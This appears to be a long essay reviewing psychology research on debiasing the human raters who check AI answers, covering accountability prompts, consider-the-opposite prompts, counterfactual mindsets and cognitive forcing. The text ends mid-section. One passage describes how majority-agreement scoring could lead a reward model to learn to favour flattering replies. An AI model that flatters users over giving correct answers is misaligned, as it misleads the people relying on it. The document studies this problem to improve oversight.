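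The advantage over simply estimating twice may come from the way Herzog and Hertwig measured it. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, found that unprompted students repeated their first estimate exactly in 20% of cases, compared with less than 1% for prompted students. Each repetition counts as zero improvement. Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median improvement, which was zero for 29 of the 51 unprompted students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

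Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people really are reluctant to change an estimate, and that a measure of accuracy should not exclude this reluctance. They accepted that the prompt's advantage depends on the measure. The comparison of errors before and after is more useful to a company that wants to know how large its raters' errors will be, and it gives no reason to add the prompt.

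The method might still suit raters who give grades or probabilities, since these can be averaged and "accept" and "reject" can't. Suppose a rater first gives an AI's answer an 80% chance of being right, and then 50% after thinking about why it might be wrong. The average is 65%, which keeps only half of the suspicion the prompt added. Herzog and Hertwig also cite a finding by Vul and Pashler that averaging two unprompted estimates helps more when more time passes between them. Showing a rater the same item again a few weeks later could therefore be an alternative to the prompt.

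### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many reasons against what they think, rather than a few, can make them surer of it. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The experimenters told some of them that the British had won and some that the Gurkhas had. These students then listed ways the other side could have won, and judged how probable the outcome would have seemed had they not known it.

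In the second of two experiments, students who had not learned the outcome gave one side a 48.3% chance of winning. Among students who knew that this side had won, those who listed no ways for the other side to win said 58.2%, a hindsight bias of about ten points. Those who had to list two ways said 54.3%, and those who had to list ten said 68.0%. Asking for ten therefore roughly doubled the bias, to about twenty points.

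Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. Students asked to list ten reasons listed almost nine, but they found it difficult and seem to have concluded that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. The harder students found the task, the more probable they judged the actual outcome, with a correlation of 0.78. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports a similar backfire when people contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes. This fits the explanation well, because frowning makes people feel effort without making them list more reasons. The two papers share some authors, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

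The obvious solution is to ask for fewer reasons. Koriat and colleagues improved calibration by asking for only one, and the car experts gave between one and three. Within that range, more arguments seemed to help. Among experts who had heard the high figure, those who thought of more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates, although the correlation of −0.39 was not quite statistically significant.

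Sanna and colleagues' data support only half of this reply. Asking for two reasons avoided the backfire, but the fall from 58.2% to 54.3% was not significant. With about 20 students in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to complete removal of the bias. In the first experiment, students who listed two reasons rated the outcome 10.5 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. They report that this difference was not significant, but it is slightly larger than the bias they found in the second experiment among students who listed no reasons. Asking for one or two reasons looks safe, but the benefit is probably small.

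A rater who becomes more confident after struggling to find objections may be reasoning well, because good objections should be hard to find when an answer is right. If a contract lawyer looks for a flaw in an AI's reasoning for ten minutes and finds none, she has good reason to trust it more. The difficulty misleads raters when it comes from something other than the quality of the answer, such as being asked for ten objections or lacking relevant knowledge.

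People can sometimes allow for the difficulty of thinking of alternatives. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes experiments in which participants had to think of either four or twelve other ways that a college football match, or the 2000 US presidential election, could have ended. Asking for twelve increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance, for whom the trend was reversed. A rater who knows nothing about contract law can easily do the same, so asking them for many alternatives may not backfire. But they can blame their ignorance just as easily when the AI is right as when it is wrong, so doing so would make them more doubtful in both cases.

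### Reasons that come from someone else

Raters don't have to think of the objections themselves. Someone else could supply them, as when a model writes arguments for both possible answers.

Supplying reasons avoids the difficulty that caused the backfire, because reading two objections takes little effort. It also gives raters information they don't have. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, adding another student's estimate improved accuracy nearly twice as much as adding a prompted second estimate of one's own. The other student was not an expert and had no special instructions, but knew different things and so made different mistakes. This suggests that if a company can afford a second rater, getting that person's independent judgment may be better than asking the first rater to argue against their own.

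Lord and colleagues used materials that made the opposite possibility noticeable, which suggests that people don't always have to come up with the contrary case on their own. Such materials can work by drawing attention to something people could have thought of themselves. But a rater who has never heard of a legal rule can't tell whether an objection about it is sound.

An objection that raters think of themselves at least makes sense to them, and they know how much they know about it. If they read a fluent objection instead, they have to judge both the objection and its source. When the source is the AI whose answer is under review, the objection may well repeat an error in the answer. Supplied objections can also act as hints. The mechanics heard that a friend thought the price was too high. Similarly, a rater who sees objections to only some answers may learn to reject any answer that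 comes with one.

### When the answer is outside the rater's expertise

None of these experiments involved an AI's answer. People considered reasons against their own beliefs, a customer's price or the outcome of a war, so any effect on raters who check AI outputs is an inference. That inference is weakest when the rater knows little about the subject. Lord and colleagues and Mussweiler and colleagues propose that people have contrary information they don't bring to mind, but a prompt can't help a rater recall a rule they never learned.

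In the contract question about the van, the AI wrongly says there is no contract. A rater with no legal training who has to give a reason why there might be one could still notice from the dates that the seller's withdrawal hadn't arrived when the buyer accepted. They could then object that it seems unfair for a letter to count before anyone has read it, which is close to the actual rule.

Now suppose the AI had correctly answered that there is a contract. Following the same prompt, the rater would look for a reason why there might not be one. He could object that the seller had already changed his mind, and that two people can't agree if one of them no longer wants to. Since this objection sounds about as convincing as the first, writing it doesn't help the rater tell which answer is right and can only make him more doubtful.

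*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for the best threshold, which shows when an objection is strong enough evidence to reject an answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the rater must be at least three times as likely to find a convincing objection to a wrong answer as to a right one. Suppose an expert finds one for 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. That ratio is exactly three, so rejecting those answers breaks even. A layperson who finds one for 50% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones has a ratio of 1.1 and should still accept the AI's answers. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the required ratio would be 19, and even the expert's objections would not be enough. These rates are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by having raters write objections to answers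 already known to be right or wrong.

On some questions, a rater may know too little to raise a specific objection. One of Recchia and colleagues' questions was about Lojban, an invented language. A rater who has never seen Lojban can write that the AI may have misremembered a rule, but could write that about every answer. When Koriat and colleagues asked people for reasons against their answers to ordinary general-knowledge questions, one in six wrote mostly the wrong kind of reason, so empty or irrelevant objections would probably be common on questions like the Lojban one.

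The prompt seems more promising if raters can look things up. The objection about the unread letter doesn't settle whether there is a contract, but it gives the rater a reason to look up when a withdrawal takes effect, which a layperson could find in a textbook in a few minutes. A prompt for such raters might therefore ask what fact would make the AI's answer wrong and where they could check it. The person who guessed that the seller's change of mind was enough would look up the same rule and find that the AI was right.

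## Making raters answer for their judgments

A rater who could settle a legal question with a textbook still needs the motivation to open it. An accountability prompt is meant to supply that motivation without teaching anything about bias, whereas a consider-the-opposite prompt can tell the rater what to look for. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments and sorted their debiasing methods into training, warnings and feedback. Accountability doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it changes the rater's social situation.

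The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who did much of the research on accountability, told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always affects how people decide, though not always for the better. He described it as who must answer to whom, for what, and under what rules. The earlier prompt about the van names a contract lawyer as the person who will question the rater, and makes the rater answer for the process as well as the verdict. The prompt doesn't reveal what the lawyer thinks. The designer chooses whether the rater reads it before or after forming a view.

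Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. They should also expect that person to care about accuracy and the reasoning behind a judgment, to be reasonably well informed, and to have a legitimate reason to ask. Under other conditions, people tend to adopt the listener's opinion or defend the one they already hold.

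### Who is listening, and whether the rater has already taken a position

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons, and promised some of them anonymity. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some of these knew nothing about the other person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and others did so afterward.

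Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side scored 1, and someone who recognised competing considerations without connecting them scored 3. The table gives the average complexity scores and the average opinions on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
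|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting to face a listener whose views they didn't know made people's thoughts more complex, but only if they wrote their thoughts down before marking their opinions. When they marked their opinions first, the same expectation made their thoughts simpler than those of people who answered anonymously. They seem to have spent their effort on reasons why they were right.

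People who knew the listener's politics shifted their opinions towards the listener's. This happened only when they had written their thoughts first, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be an automatic, low-effort response. The researchers concluded that people had reasoned their way to the listener's perspective. A rater who does the same could write a careful, sincere explanation for a verdict that the reviewer's known opinion had largely determined, and an auditor reading it would have trouble noticing that influence.

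More complex thoughts about the death penalty are not necessarily more correct, and even the highest average in the table is well below 3. However, Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarise some evidence on accuracy from an earlier experiment by Tetlock and Kim, in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions predicted more accurately and were more realistic about how likely they were to be right.

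The timing of the notice matters too. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, describes an experiment in which people judged the defendant in a murder trial. People in such experiments tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first. Telling participants beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict removed this tendency, but telling them after they had read the evidence did not, because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence. Similarly, a rater who first sees an accountability prompt next to the submit button has already read the AI's answer with whatever care seemed necessary.

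Many experiments on AI advice, including Recchia and colleagues', ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. These results suggest that raters who expect to defend that first answer to a reviewer may hold to it more stubbornly when the AI correctly contradicts them. This is an inference, since the opinions in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment were political and no AI was involved. But the anonymous participants' thoughts did not become simpler after they had marked their opinions, so a company could reasonably record the first answer and promise raters that the reviewer will never see it.

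### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be held accountable for how a decision turns out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Simonson and Staw (1992) compared the two among people who had put money into a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be evaluated on how they made their decisions were less inclined to keep funding the product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. People whose standing depends on an earlier choice having been right may see more spending as the only way to rescue that choice.

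Outcome accountability has a better record in forecasting research. In a ten-month tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their thinking, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their thinking, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability, however, led people to share knowledge that helped others forecast.

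The difference probably has to do with feedback. A forecaster soon learns whether the event happened and can drop a method that doesn't work, even if it sounds respectable. People who must defend their process have more reason to keep such a method. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, by contrast, people got the bad news when they already had a position to protect.

Raters rarely get feedback as clear as a forecaster's. A company that knew which of the AI's answers were wrong wouldn't need anyone to check them, except to test the raters. No later event will show which of two condolence letters was better. Holding raters accountable for correct labels usually means comparing their labels with a reviewer's, which gives them a reason to guess the reviewer's opinion. Asking raters how they checked an answer partly avoids this, because a reviewer can see whether a rater looked up the rule on posted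 withdrawals even if the reviewer hasn't decided whether there was a contract.

### Accountability and automation bias

The most relevant experiments come from aviation research, where people supervise an automated aid much as a rater checks an AI. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the kind of task involved. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half of the 80 students, an automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

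The aid caused two kinds of error. On six occasions it failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other occasions, it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed this wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter of them followed it every time. Nobody in this experiment had to justify anything, so the results show how strong the bias can be without accountability.

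*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) then tested whether accountability would help on a simulated flight task of this kind. The researchers made some people answer for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups missed fewer of the events the aid failed to report and followed less of its wrong advice. The researchers attributed the missed events to lapses of attention. They thought people followed wrong advice partly because they didn't consider other information and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was better than their own.

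This is good evidence that accountability can make people check, but weaker evidence that it helps when checking is difficult. A student who doubted the aid could glance at an instrument that was always right, so more attention led almost directly to fewer errors. A rater who doubts an AI's translation from Lojban has no such instrument. Even in law, where a textbook could settle the matter, checking may take ten minutes instead of a second. The benefits are also limited because, according to Lerner and Tetlock's review, accountability mainly reduces biases that come from too little effort or attention.

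A study of professional pilots was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots fly simulated routes that included opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so the experimenters' reminder may have added little. The same could be true of experienced raters whose employers already audit their work.

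In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat search, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. Accountability may have made people rely less on the poor aid, but the difference could also have disappeared because students with the better aid did worse. The result would be more convincing with an improvement in accuracy among those using the 60% aid.

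Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested a situation more like online labelling, with no supervisor in the room. Forty people shared resources with a computer-controlled partner in a simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, also reports a 40-person experiment of this kind, with the main result given in the title. In Wilkins's analysis, the two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the person's and the partner's separate scores, but not in the combined score. Expecting an interview therefore changed people's behaviour without clearly improving the joint result. People who expected the interview also didn't report feeling significantly better prepared to justify their decisions.

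None of these experiments involved a language model, and there is little direct evidence about how accountability prompts affect people who check language models, so the effect has to be inferred from experiments with simpler machines. Unlike an aid that reports a gauge reading, a language model can argue for its advice and give the rater a page of reasons to accept a wrong answer.

### Giving weight to irrelevant details

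People can also put effort into the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. They asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for more than two months. Other students had judged such details useless for predicting grades. The experimenters told participants they didn't have to use the information.

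On a scale where 3.0 was an average grade, unaccountable students who knew only Robert's study hours made predictions that differed from the average by about 0.58. The irrelevant details cut that difference by a little under half, to 0.32. Among students who expected to discuss their impressions in a taped interview, the details cut it by about four fifths, from 0.62 to 0.11. The same pattern appeared when students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

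When the additional details were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable students made more extreme predictions than unaccountable students (0.78 against 0.67), so they weren't just playing safe by predicting the average. They used more of everything they read. For example, one student wrote that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would lower his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

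*The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports, however, that accountability did not change the size of the dilution effect in earlier studies of auditors. Auditors routinely justify their work to others, so they may have learned which details to leave out, or those in the comparison group may have felt accountable too.

Many details in AI answers, such as neat headings, a confident tone or a polite apology, don't help a rater judge whether the answer is right. A rater who must explain a verdict may look for things to mention and then give them weight. In the van question, the order of the dates matters only in combination with the rule about when a withdrawal takes effect. But a layperson who has to explain the verdict might add that the seller wrote promptly, that the buyer waited a day, and that the AI's answer considered both letters. Asking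 raters only for the fact that decides their verdict, instead of a full account of their thinking, might reduce this problem. None of the experiments above tested this.

### Choosing the answer that is easiest to defend

Accountability can also strengthen a bias if the biased answer is easier to justify, as Lerner and Tetlock note. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites research in which accountable people became more susceptible to plausible but faulty reasoning and more averse to risk and ambiguity.

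An AI's answer often includes reasons that a rater can repeat to justify approving it. The rater who approves the answer about the van can tell the lawyer that the seller withdrew before the buyer accepted. To reject it, the rater has to explain without help why the AI was wrong. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly propose that managers who report to others may rely on an algorithm's advice because they expect their audience to value it. If this hypothesis holds for raters, an accountability prompt could make them more willing to accept AI answers and so worsen automation bias.

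The reviewer's choice of which answers to audit could push the threshold the other way. Suppose a company audits only the answers that raters approved, since only those reach customers. A rater who misses an error has to explain it, but one who wrongly rejects an answer never hears about it. It is then safest for raters to reject anything doubtful. Customers would see fewer errors, but the company would also throw away many right answers. Auditing rejections at the same rate as approvals would at least make raters answer for both kinds of mistake.

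The aviation results leave this question open, because missing an unreported event and following wrong advice are both forms of over-reliance.

### Clients, auditors and other raters

Research on workplace appraisals comes closer to labelling, because the people in it are also raters. In *Effects of Rater Accountability*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students rate performance in a videotaped simulation. Those who had to justify their ratings rated more accurately. However, Hall (2015) lists an experiment by Klimoski and Inks among the harmful effects of accountability. Raters who expected to discuss their ratings with the worker moved them towards the worker's own assessment. Unlike the raters in Mero and Motowidlo's study, they knew the opinion of the person they had to answer to.

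Raters of AI outputs may answer to the client that ordered the labels, a quality auditor or, in effect, each other. Raters usually know some of the client's views, because the client writes the guidelines and returns work it dislikes. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertisements with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. It also made them more confident, whether or not they were right.

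Raters should sometimes defer to the client's preferences. If a company wants its chatbot to write short, formal replies, a rater who prefers chatty ones should set that preference aside. This deference becomes a problem when raters extend it to questions of fact. A rater who has noticed that a client's accepted labels favour warm replies may choose the reply that agrees with the user about Sydney, even though the client would want the correction if asked.

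An auditor who has no stake in a particular verdict and asks how the rater checked it comes closest to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. But the auditor's views won't stay unknown for long, because raters learn a little more about what passes from every batch returned during a six-week contract. A company could rotate auditors or have them ask about the checking without revealing their own verdict. It should probably also limit how often it questions raters. In Tetlock and colleagues' experiment, accountable people were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), although they also enjoyed the experiment more. If strain biases labels, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, constant auditing would carry its own risk of bias.

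The third kind of reviewer is a majority of other raters. Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority is cheap and needs no answer key, but it can reward them for sharing the majority's mistakes. Suppose a company compares each label with the majority choice of five other raters, who judge independently. On four fifths of the pairs, each of the five has an 80% chance of picking the better reply, so the majority is right 94% of the time. On the remaining fifth, the worse reply flatters the user and each has a 70% chance of picking it, so the majority picks the flattering reply 84% of the time.

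Suppose two raters can always tell which reply is better. One always labels honestly. The other labels the ordinary pairs honestly but picks the flattering reply on the rest, because that is what other people will choose.

| | Correct labels | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 100% | 79% |
| Conforming rater | 80% | 92% |

If the company dismisses every rater below 80% agreement, it loses the one who never makes a mistake. The reward model then learns to favor flattery from the conforming rater's labels, while the agreement figures look excellent. These rates are invented, but any bias that most raters share has the same effect.

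Scoring raters by how often they agree with each other works when most of them judge every kind of item correctly, because a rater then matches the others best by being right. It fails on items that most raters get wrong, which is where debiasing would be most useful. If a prompt helped a few raters resist flattery while most were still swayed by it, the scores of those few would fall. The company can protect them by mixing in pairs for which it already knows the better reply, including some that most people get wrong, and by having an auditor read the reasons behind minority labels before counting them as errors.

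### Paying for accuracy

Payment and accountability are easy to confuse because both raise the stakes. A bonus for accuracy rewards a correct label but doesn't require the rater to explain it, and someone has to know which labels are correct to pay the bonus. A reviewer can question a rater's reasoning without an answer key or a bonus.

Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that making a judgment more important can increase overconfidence, while accountability reduces it. A person with more at stake may try harder to support a first answer, whereas someone who expects questions from a stranger has a reason to imagine the objections. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance ratings, separated accountability from stakes by having some raters expect feedback on their justifications and others expect a reward.

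Pay still affects whether an accountability prompt can work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance on AI comes partly from badly aligned incentives in how people usually work with AI advice, not only from human failings. A rater who earns a fixed amount per item loses money by spending ten minutes with a contract textbook, while approving the AI's answer takes seconds and is usually right. If an auditor questions one item in a hundred, the rater may reasonably accept being questioned occasionally. Paying for time spent checking would remove this conflict without favoring either verdict. A bonus for matching the auditor's verdict would increase the pressure to conform, even if the company called it a reward for accuracy.

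## Asking "what if", and requiring a check before acceptance

A rater with the time and motivation to check an answer still has to decide where to begin. A counterfactual prompt gives them a small test, such as working out whether the AI's reasoning about the van would still make sense if the seller's second letter had been lost.

A consider-the-opposite prompt has raters assume that the verdict is wrong, which pushes them towards rejecting both right and wrong answers. A counterfactual prompt changes the facts instead, without assuming a mistake. Suppose the AI had correctly found a contract, because a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives. If the letter were lost, the same reasoning would still give a contract, as a buyer who never heard of any withdrawal would expect. The right answer passes a test that the wrong one fails, so in principle the prompt could help raters tell right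 answers from wrong ones without making them more suspicious of every answer.

This works only if the rater has some idea of what should happen in the changed case. A sense of fairness is enough for the lost letter, but few people have any intuitions about Lojban grammar. The prompt also has to change a fact that the error depends on. If it had changed the seller's offer from a van to a lorry, both the right and the wrong reasoning would have passed.

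Counterfactual prompts are easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations, in which an AI states what would have changed its answer. A lender's system might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. In the van case, the AI might say that it would have found a contract if the buyer had posted the acceptance on Monday. That is true under both the AI's mistaken rule and the correct one, so a layperson would find nothing odd in it. The AI chose which fact to change, and its choice happens not to expose the error. It also worked out the consequence, which a counterfactual prompt leaves to the rater.

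### Thinking about what might have been

Most of the psychological research tests whether imagining a different outcome to one event changes how people think about an unrelated problem afterwards. Researchers call this lingering effect a counterfactual mindset. Inducing it is a less direct approach than asking people a question about the answer on the screen.

They usually create it with a short story. Galinsky and Kray's *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know* describes a version in which a woman called Sue is at a rock concert and moves to an empty seat nearer the stage. The person now in her old seat then wins a valuable prize in a draw. Readers tend to think that Sue would have won if only she had stayed. In the comparison story, Sue never moves, and someone in another seat wins.

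Galinsky and Moskowitz's *Counterfactuals as Behavioral Primes* (2000) reported the first experiments on individuals. By Galinsky and Kray's account, people who had read a story with an obvious "if only" showed less confirmation bias, choosing more questions that could disprove the hypothesis they were testing. Kray and Galinsky's *The debiasing effect of counterfactual mind-sets* (2003) extended the finding to groups. The more counterfactual thoughts the story produced, the more information people looked for that might contradict their preferred view.

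Galinsky and Kray later tested whether groups reached the right answer. They gave 90 business students, in groups of three, a murder mystery and divided the decisive clues among the members of each group, so nobody could solve the case alone. After each member read the evidence, the group spent five minutes on one of the two concert stories, presented as a team-building exercise, and then discussed the case. Of the groups that read about the lost prize, 66% named the guilty suspect, compared with 23% of the others. The analysis included only 28 groups, so these percentages represent about 10 of 15 groups and 3 of 13.

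The story seems to have helped by changing what people talked about. Groups that read about the lost prize discussed an average of 4.1 clues that only one member had seen, compared with 3.2 in the other groups. A second experiment gave similar results with a story about how things could have gone worse. Galinsky and Kray also cite research in which groups that had to justify their decision to someone else focused even more on what every member already knew. If a company has several raters discuss difficult outputs together, an accountability prompt might therefore narrow their discussion, while a counterfactual mindset might broaden it.

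The mindset can also help people who work alone. In *Thinking Within the Box*, Kray, Galinsky and Wong (2006) gave 135 students logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. After a correction for guessing, students who had first read a story with an obvious "if only" averaged 7.92 out of 24, compared with 6.09 for those who had read the comparison story and 5.95 for those who had read no story. The first group didn't attempt significantly more questions, so they seem to have reasoned better and not just faster.

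Krishnamurthy and Sivaraman found that counterfactual thinking made people examine persuasive messages more closely and helped them tell strong arguments from weak ones. Kray and colleagues mention this result only in passing, but it is perhaps the most relevant one for raters, who have to do much the same when they read an AI's confident explanation.

### Tasks that the mindset makes harder

Counterfactual thinking made people worse at a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Galinsky and Moskowitz found that people in a counterfactual mindset were more likely to turn over the 4 as well, although nothing on its back could break the rule. Byrne and Tasso had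 found the same error independently.

Kray and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by proposing that counterfactual thinking makes people look for connections. A reader who imagines that Sue would have won if she had stayed has to link her move to the result. The same habit helps with puzzles about who can sit next to whom at dinner, but in the card puzzle it leads people to mistakenly read the link between vowels and even numbers in both directions. A rater could make a similar mistake by noticing that sound legal answers usually cite a rule, then treating any answer that cites a rule as sound.

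Looking for connections also keeps people close to the material they are given. Kray and colleagues asked 29 students to invent names for products such as pasta and painkillers, after showing them examples and telling them not to copy them. Students in the counterfactual mindset came up with an average of 1.26 names that avoided the examples' endings, compared with 2.70 for the others. When 50 students did two tasks in a row, the mindset made them better at finding a word that linked three others, but they produced fewer original product names.

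Judging an AI's answer is usually more like solving the logic puzzles than inventing names. But some raters have to think of new ways to make a model misbehave, and they might do worse if a prompt kept their attention on familiar examples. Raters may also need to think beyond the text of an answer to notice what it left out, although none of these experiments tested that.

This research is a weak basis for predicting how counterfactual prompts will affect raters. Adam Galinsky co-wrote most of the studies, and several of them were small. More importantly, nobody asked the participants to imagine anything different about the problem they were solving. Kray and colleagues point out that explicit "what if" questions might have other effects, and might even encourage original ideas. They also leave open how the mindset compares with considering the opposite, but suggest that it may cause less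 resentment, because people who read a story about a concert aren't being told to be more critical.

### Making people think before they accept

A designer who has chosen a question for raters must also decide when they see it and whether they can skip it. Cognitive forcing concerns those decisions. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause can interrupt a hasty diagnosis. This differs from teaching doctors about bias in advance. A design can also force people to think without asking them a question.

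Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in three designs. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but a similar flavour. People made both choices from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. The rest of the time, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

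In the first design, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. None of the designs asked people why the AI might be wrong, although some later papers describe the experiment as if they did. The experiment tested timing and delay, so it is only indirect evidence about debiasing prompts.

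The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom used two designs. The comparison groups either saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with its confidence level, or had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
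| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had no AI. Overall, they also did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

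Forcing tripled the share of right ingredients that people found when the AI was wrong but barely changed their overall accuracy, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for questions where the AI was right, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, then when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. That loss of 5 points on three quarters of the questions nearly cancels out the gain of 19 points on the rest.

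At those rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by two or three points. The break-even point is uncertain because it comes from rounded averages and the five-point loss could be partly chance.

These designs would also need changes before raters could use them. People who seek advice can manage without the AI's suggestion, but someone whose job is to judge an AI's answer has to see it eventually. A company could show the question first and reveal the answer after 30 seconds, or after the rater has written down a view. This would be harder for a preference label, because there may be nothing to decide until both replies are visible.

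### Who gains from forcing

Need for Cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing would mainly help people who scored high on it, so they gave participants a short questionnaire and split them at the median score.

Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefits the first group more and could widen the gap between the two groups.

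The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than that conclusion suggests. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two effects differing, and chance could easily explain the gap between falls of 20 and 13 points. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly raised the share of right ingredients found in both groups, by 21 points in the first and 17 in the second. The groups differed more clearly in how often people got the complete decision right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and only from 3% to about 6% in the second.

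People who enjoyed thinking followed the AI's wrong choice more often to begin with, while the others more often made a different mistake of their own. Hiring people who enjoy thinking might therefore not reduce a company's over-reliance on AI. Someone who works carefully through an AI's explanation can still be persuaded by it.

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues studied this approach in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that explanations designed to prompt deeper reasoning, including partial ones, have reduced over-reliance, but they warn that adding explanations to an already long and complex output may make it more tiring to review.

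### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most direct test of a counterfactual prompt on AI outputs. They gave 214 people five writing tasks that an AI had already done, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw the AI's plan of four to six steps and the draft based on it. They had to say how close the work was to being ready and write feedback on what needed fixing.

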